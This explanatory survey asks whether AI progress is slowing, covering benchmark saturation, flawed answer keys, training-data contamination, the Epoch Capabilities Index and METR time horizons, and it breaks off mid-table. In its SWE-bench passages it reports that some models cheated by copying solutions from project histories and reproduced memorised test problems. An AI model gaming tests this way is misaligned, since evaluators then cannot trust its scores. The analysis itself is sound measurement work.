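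The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models with at most one billion. But it needs data from the first fifth of a run, so developers can't use it to decide whether to start a much larger one. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, not on writing or programming.

### When larger models do worse

In some cases a lower loss reduces the score, which researchers call inverse scaling. The usual formulas assume this never happens. Inverse scaling was one of the irregular patterns among the 46 tasks, and it would be a serious limit for any ability it affected, since more compute would make the model worse at it.

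A test can produce inverse scaling if the correct answer is unlikely in ordinary text. Suppose the task is to write a well-known proverb with a different last word. A very small model might copy the new word from the prompt. A larger one has learned the proverb and is more likely to finish it in the usual way, which is wrong here. A still larger model may have learned the proverb and also follow the instruction. The score would then fall and later rise as model size increases.

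Some published results did reverse like this. Hu and colleagues cite 2023 work on tasks where performance fell with scale and then recovered, in a U shape. Wei and colleagues describe a similar reversal when models were trained to follow written instructions. The training made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at tasks they had not seen before, and only models with roughly 100 billion improved. Other researchers soon got the benefit from much smaller models of a different design, so the reversal depended on design as well as size.

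These recoveries make inverse scaling poor evidence of a permanent limit, but they don't guarantee that other cases will recover. A researcher who sees scores falling has to test larger models and other versions of the task before drawing a conclusion. If scores are still falling at the largest available model, the researcher can't tell from the data whether they will recover.

### Learning from models that already exist

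Observational methods, such as the one Ruan and others used in 2024, avoid the cost of new training runs by using the published scores of finished models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the differences between them. Researchers can then relate those factors to compute. They have less control than they would with new training runs, because the models differ in their data, design and post-training as well as in size.

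Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with these differences by looking only at scores near the top of the range. They collected results for about 5,000 open models and tested about 2,400 more. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score at each level of pretraining compute. The curve estimates the score a developer with that much compute can reach using good current methods. They chose the 98th percentile because a few outliers would distort a curve through the highest scores.

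They tested whether the edge changes over time by dividing the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting the curve to one period and checking it on the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Edge at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the edge hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
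| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Moved clearly |

For the first four benchmarks, the share of later models below the edge stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This check isn't very demanding, because a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The edge also held for most of the newly tested models, some released as late as March 2026, though mathematics was again the main exception.

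If the edge (the best scores at a given amount of pretraining compute) moves up, better methods are raising scores without more pretraining. If it doesn't, better post-training isn't raising the best scores, and developers have to scale up to improve them. Base models already score close to the edge on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of it on mathematics and instruction-following, which leaves more for post-training to add on those tasks.

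Zhang and colleagues also estimated the edge for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro increase is consistent with the stable edge in the table because this estimate holds the number of parameters fixed, not compute, and developers can train a model of the same size on far more text.

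An S-shaped curve always levels off, so every fit of this kind includes an estimated ceiling. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at amounts of compute that both the earlier and the later models covered, so the ceilings are untested as forecasts for larger models. Such ceilings can be far off. In mathematics, treating the early edge for 13-billion-parameter models as the most that models of that size could achieve would have been wrong by 91 percentage points.

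## When benchmark scores stop rising, what has stopped?

A benchmark score can go flat while models are still improving. The test may have no harder questions left, or its answer key may contain mistakes. Random variation can hide small gains. If the questions were in earlier models' training data, those models' scores were too high, so later progress looks smaller than it was. The table gives a check for each cause.

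| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The models have stopped improving | Newer models do no better on harder questions of the same kind, with answers that experts have verified |
| The test has no room left | The best models score close to 100%, and a harder test separates them again |
| The answer key or the marking is wrong | Experts solve the failed questions again and agree with the models |
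| Noise hides the gains | The gains are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of one model |
| Models trained on the test questions | Models can recite questions or solutions, and do worse on new questions of the same kind |

Several causes can be at work in the same test, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

### How many tests no longer separate the best models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected leaderboard scores for 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if its best models score near the highest level the test allows and chance could explain the differences between them. If the scores are close together but well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnant. A stagnant benchmark may start separating models again when a new type of model appears.

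Their saturation index measures how close together the top scores are. It takes the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divides it by SE, an estimate of how large a gap chance could produce on a test with n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. SE is therefore √[(0.0079 + 0.0177) / 22.4], or 0.034. The gap of 0.010 gives R = 0.30 and an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, the gap was 0.114 and SE was 0.093, which gives R = 1.23 and an index of 0.22.

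The formula divides by √n where a normal standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the ordinary formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which moves it from their "very high" category to "low". Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five categories, although their order remains much the same. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

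By the original formula, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high index (at least 0.7). The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also rates some stagnant benchmarks as high. LiveBench, a test whose operators regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored about 79%. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the models, the questions or noise caused the plateau. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* applies the index by type of task and finds that scores on writing tests mostly bunch together well below full marks, while scores on saturated mathematics tests are close to the maximum.

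The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age remained a predictor in a model that included the other features. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually adapt their models to familiar tests. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions make SE smaller, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

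Several supposed protections against saturation made no measurable difference. Benchmarks that required free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones, and those with varied wording did no better than those built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private showed no benefit either, but only four benchmarks were private, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Tests written by experts saturated less than others of similar age.

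### When the answer key is wrong

A model that answers a question correctly still loses the mark if the answer key is wrong, and improving the model won't recover it. If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and successive models will appear to approach a limit there.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came close to reporting such a ceiling. Its 50 unpublished calculations came from theoretical physicists, and each would typically take a specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and software tools, solved 49 of them. Several more of its answers were initially marked wrong. When the physicists rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

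No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve and requires reading the question's terms somewhat loosely. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, but Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once under each set of conditions, so chance could easily explain its three-problem deficit.

TheoPhysEval also exposes a weakness of the saturation index. The fifth-best model solved only 21 problems, which gives an index of about 0.0002 and puts the test in the lowest category of saturation, even though the best model has almost no room left to improve. The test can still be used to compare weaker models, but it can no longer show whether the strongest ones are improving.

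*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic search for such errors. Physicists examined six widely used physics tests and classified 308 errors. Only 19 were mistakes by the model under test, which was usually GPT-5.6 Sol. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was flawed, and in 95 the marking system had rejected a correct answer. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

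The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on three of the tests before and after the corrections.

| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

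The gain on Humanity's Last Exam calls for some caution. The physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt and removed the flawed ones, so any flawed questions it had passed stayed in. The model's score works out to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the corrections and 91 out of 116 afterwards, so the percentage rose because the test got shorter.

The result on CMT-Benchmark is stronger. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same marking method throughout, and the score still rose by 26 points. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers for CritPt, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they examined, before they repaired any wording. If it had failed all 14 problems they left out, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, twice the published result.

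The models do make some real mistakes. In all four attempts at one particle physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. If models had stopped improving, new versions would keep making mistakes like this on questions experts had confirmed were sound.

### Noise and memorized solutions

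Suppose two models each score about 80% on a test of 500 questions. With a different random sample of questions, the difference between their scores could easily have changed by five percentage points. Comparing the models question by question reduces this uncertainty because both answered the same questions, but a gain of one or two points may still be due to chance.

Scores also vary from moment to moment during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the last 30 saved versions of one-billion-parameter models and found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points. A developer who tested only one version of each model could mistake a chance low score for a slowdown.

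Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest score gap between any two models of similar compute, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few saved versions, also divided by the average. Using models that other researchers had trained on 25 text collections, they checked how often ranking the collections by small models' scores gave the same order as ranking them by larger models' scores. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so on its own.

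Adding questions doesn't always improve this ratio. On MMLU, 16 well-chosen subjects had a better ratio than all 57. Changing what the test measures often helps more. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 when the score was based on the probability the model assigned to the correct solution instead of the number of problems it solved.

A low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would overlap by chance, so the ratio can help find errors but can't replace checking the questions.

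Training on test questions is harder to detect, and it can occur in the same benchmark as a faulty answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and automated tests check each solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

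If nobody could solve those 82 problems from their descriptions, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best result. That could explain why scores are rising more slowly, even if the models are improving as fast as before. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning referred to release notes containing a detail that the tests required but the description left out.

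OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Flawed tests were therefore lowering the scores while memorized solutions were raising them, which makes both the level and the slowdown hard to interpret. Measuring the models' actual ability would require new problems written after they finished training.

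### Small gains near the top

Even a clean test can make large improvements look trivial once scores are high. In the earlier example of a task that a single mistake spoils, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% takes the length that a model has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the length H that a model with accuracy p per step finishes with probability s:

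H = ln(s) / ln(p)

On a test of single steps, the tenfold gain in length appears as an improvement of less than one percentage point. On 500 questions, the weaker model would make about five mistakes and the stronger one none or one, a difference that random variation could almost hide.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally difficult, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would give about a 50% chance,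 so its accuracy must have dropped after the first step.

Part of the drop came from longer conversations, but the models' own mistakes made it worse. Inserting wrong answers into the earlier conversation lowered accuracy on the hundredth turn, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Larger models handled long, error-free conversations better but were still affected by earlier mistakes. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong.

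The formula therefore overestimates the performance of models that answer immediately and repeat their earlier errors. But adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where some steps are far harder than others.

The team then asked models to add many numbers in a single answer and measured the longest list each could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the formula held, these results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. The two models would therefore have looked practically identical on a test of single additions, even though GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

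### How long do harder tests last?

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, less than five months after making it.

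OpenAI's automated review, supervised by researchers, classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. If the tests for all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, a model could legitimately score at most 66% to 73%, less than models had already achieved. Some of the tests instead accepted incomplete solutions, which partly explains the discrepancy. Leaving those tasks out raises the limit to about 76%, which is still below the best score.

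Some models may have guessed the unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. On either estimate, the rise to 80.3% doesn't reliably measure how much the models improved at programming.

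Scores on physics tests have also quickly approached the maximum. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) reported that models failed most of its research-level problems. When TheoPhysEval came out twenty months later, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, already solved all but one of its problems. The comparison is only rough because the two tests use different problems, but the physicists behind TheoPhysEval were asked for the hardest problems they could supply.

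Scores have more room to rise on another test from October 2026. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can derive published results and work out what would follow if a theory's assumptions changed. Five models scored between 49% and 68% on the derivations and, without outside sources, between 19% and 74% on the changed assumptions. Access to tools helped four of them, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments. Given what Ansari and colleagues found in older physics tests, experts should check the reference solutions before anyone attributes the lost marks to the models' limits.

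Nearly full marks on these tests don't show that models can do everything a physicist does. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents hadn't fully solved any of them. Open problems leave plenty of room for improvement, but they have no answer key, so experts have to judge each attempted solution.

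## Can trends across successive models reveal a slowdown?

When researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones. To find out whether progress has slowed over several years, they need a scale that stays usable when individual tests are replaced. The two most widely used are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. On either scale, a slowdown would appear as smaller yearly gains from new models.

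### How the ECI joins different tests

The ECI is based on item response theory, a statistical method that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each test has a difficulty, b. The chance of success depends on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The constant a sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for the questions in a mathematics index, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that predict scores closest to all the recorded ones.

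The invented example below has a = 1 for both tests and sets the difficulty of the easy test at 0.

| | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Models A and C have no test in common, but model B took both A's easy test and C's hard one. B scored 88% on the easy test, which puts its ability at 2 on a scale where that test's difficulty is 0. B scored 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. C scored 73% on the hard test, which puts C's ability at 4.

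An error in B's scores would therefore also affect C. If B had seen some of the hard test's questions in training and scored 50%, the program would put the test's difficulty at 2 and C's ability at 3. C's gain over B would then appear to be half its true size, even though C's own score was accurate. The real index uses many models and tests to link its scale, so a single bad score distorts it less.

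The method can't get much information from a saturated test either. On the easy test, models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3%.

The units of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates every other score relative to those two. The table shows some of Epoch AI's published scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
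| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The best score rose by less than one point in the year after GPT-4's release, then by almost 16 points in the next ten months. An analyst looking at the scores in early 2024 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that progress had reached a plateau. Even the flat year is uncertain, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide. Epoch AI also lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9, about four points below the March version.

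### How to read a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure with an easily understood unit. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, which means it completes about half of the tasks that take people that long.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR collects the data. METR times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program checks the results. The time the model takes doesn't count.

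METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. With p as the chance of success and t as the human time in minutes, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Each doubling of the human time lowers the left-hand side by β. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or about two hours. On the same curve, it has a 92% chance of success on 8-minute tasks, 77% on 32-minute tasks and 23% on tasks of eight and a half hours. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of 26 minutes or less, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably do every task that takes a person less than two hours.

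The 80% figure comes from the same two constants as the 50% figure, so it isn't an independent measurement. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. New successes on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the success rate it predicts for short tasks.

METR's blog post about the original study (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. The post suggests that models struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. But the curve relating success to human time compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so it doesn't show when a model fails within a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that inferring this from the curve would require knowing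 whether long tasks begin much like short ones, which is an open empirical question.

### The trends up to November 2026

METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

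METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models using a larger set of tasks. The new horizons mostly fell within the uncertainty of the old ones, but this is only weak confirmation because 155 of the 170 tasks in the older data are also among the 228 in the newer data. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reports a doubling time of about four months, based on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the revised horizons. The revision left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so some of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four may come from giving the slow early years less weight.

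METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

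Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR would have to repeat the same tasks with several generations of models to show a plateau in judgment.

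Epoch AI found that the best ECI score also began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1.

To see how firmly the data support an acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the results of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. For the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models' line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

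The remaining measure was WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Its results fitted a single straight line, with no acceleration. This may be because developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

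The comparison was also better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. Epoch AI required its five smooth curves to stay straight or bend upwards. Only the two fits that allowed separate straight segments could have shown progress slowing, and none of the eight fits levelled off.

### One speed-up per company

A chart of the best score from any company can combine several unrelated changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger separated the ECI scores by company in November 2026. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's progress was nearly linear before and after its change. OpenAI led for a while after 2024, so the industry's trend during that time was practically the same as OpenAI's.

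In nostalgebraist's data, each company doubled its pace once. If the whole industry had sped up twice, the pace would now be about four times what it was before 2024. The second change may have occurred only because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, it is weak evidence about whether another change is coming.

The combined chart could hide a slowdown in the same way. If one company stopped improving while a competitor overtook it, the best score would keep rising. A limit on a particular training method would appear first in the results of the companies that depended on that method, so analysts need to look at each company separately.

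According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. This recent speed-up is hard to examine because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

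The chart that METR was allowed to publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew it with different groups of models. METR had ruled out a single jump with no change in slope, but dprkay found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted well. The two readings give different forecasts because a doubled slope keeps adding to the lead in later years, while a one-off jump does not.

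### How accurate are the time horizons?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. They fitted the curve to some families of related tasks and checked its predictions on the others. Its average results were better than those of METR's approach on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

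Their curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for an AI, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods almost agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their rescaled estimates of the models' abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's numbers may therefore be good measures of general ability on these tasks even where they are poor estimates of task length.

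Nobody knows how difficulty depends on the time a task takes a human once tasks are longer than about a day. If the curve became twice as steep there, a model would need twice the gain in ability to double its horizon. The doubling time would go from 3.6 to 7.2 months, even though models were improving as fast as before. A flatter curve would shorten the doubling time and could hide a real slowdown.

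Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts give less information than their number suggests. If the attempts were independent, a model would have succeeded every time or failed every time in about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty, and METR needs more tasks.

The human times introduce another kind of error. METR treats the average time for each task as exact and ignores failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain:

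- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

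An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Those people would finish faster than typical engineers, which would make recent models' horizons too short and the measured doubling time too long.

Choices in the analysis also affect the results more than they used to. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Barry explains that the results have become more sensitive because the best models now succeed at most of the tasks. Such a correction changes the shape of the trend at its end, where an analyst would look for a slowdown.

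### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes what happened as the tasks ran out. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

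Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered her original central forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR used longer tasks and estimated a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is well above Cotra's original forecast but far below her revised one. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from five hours in November 2025 gives about 50 hours a year later, so a fast exponential would have been closer than either forecast.

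An earlier expectation had instead been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, but models improved only somewhat faster than the historical trend.

The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. Only 19 tasks in the set took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If it had solved all 19 every time, the data would have put no upper limit on its horizon. Long tasks are also more likely to have a rough estimate instead of a measured human time, because paying several engineers to spend days or weeks on the same task is expensive.

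METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its results or make it skip some releases. The resulting gaps in the chart could make progress look slower until the next measured model appears.

Cotra also questions whether time remains a meaningful measure of difficulty for work that takes weeks. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually breaks down into pieces that different people can do in parallel. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into pieces of that size, its horizon might suddenly become almost unlimited without much improvement in its underlying ability.

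Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of a single person. Projects that are easy to divide would then count as shorter, but METR would need to find out how long teams take.

### Shorter horizons on real work

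METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, while ordinary work often has neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce, which assumes that progress on these tasks carries over to other jobs. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that cast doubt on this assumption. METR found little connection between how long video understanding tasks take people and how well AI does on them, and other researchers found that the time people need was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of work tasks.

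In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into METR horizons at 80% success and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The best model of September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times its horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 177 times its horizon of about 9 minutes in Google's.

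These ratios don't refute METR's measurements, because Naam compared different tasks and used a conversion instead of METR's own results for each model. Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

Impossible tasks shorten a model's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. The earlier model had a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, it would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would fall to 5 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only to 85 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80%.

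This could explain part of the gap, but a factor of five would still leave a six- to eightfold difference for the matched models. Much of the rest may come from real weaknesses in handling vague goals, unfamiliar systems and work that software can't check. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, models could keep doubling their horizons on METR's tasks while companies see much smaller gains in their own work. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, particularly if its staff began giving the models harder work as they improved.

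### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so many people expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve, which begins like an exponential and later levels off. The trouble is that the two are almost identical until the curve gets close to its ceiling. For the standard S-curve, called the logistic, a quantity y with a ceiling K grows at the rate

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

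Here r is the initial growth rate, when y is tiny. When y reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%. The value of y is also 10% lower than an exponential with the same beginning, because the two percentage differences are always equal for this curve.

The table applies this to time horizons. It assumes that the horizon is now 40 hours, that it originally doubled every 3.6 months, and that its ceiling is 320 hours, three doublings away.

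| Months from now | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
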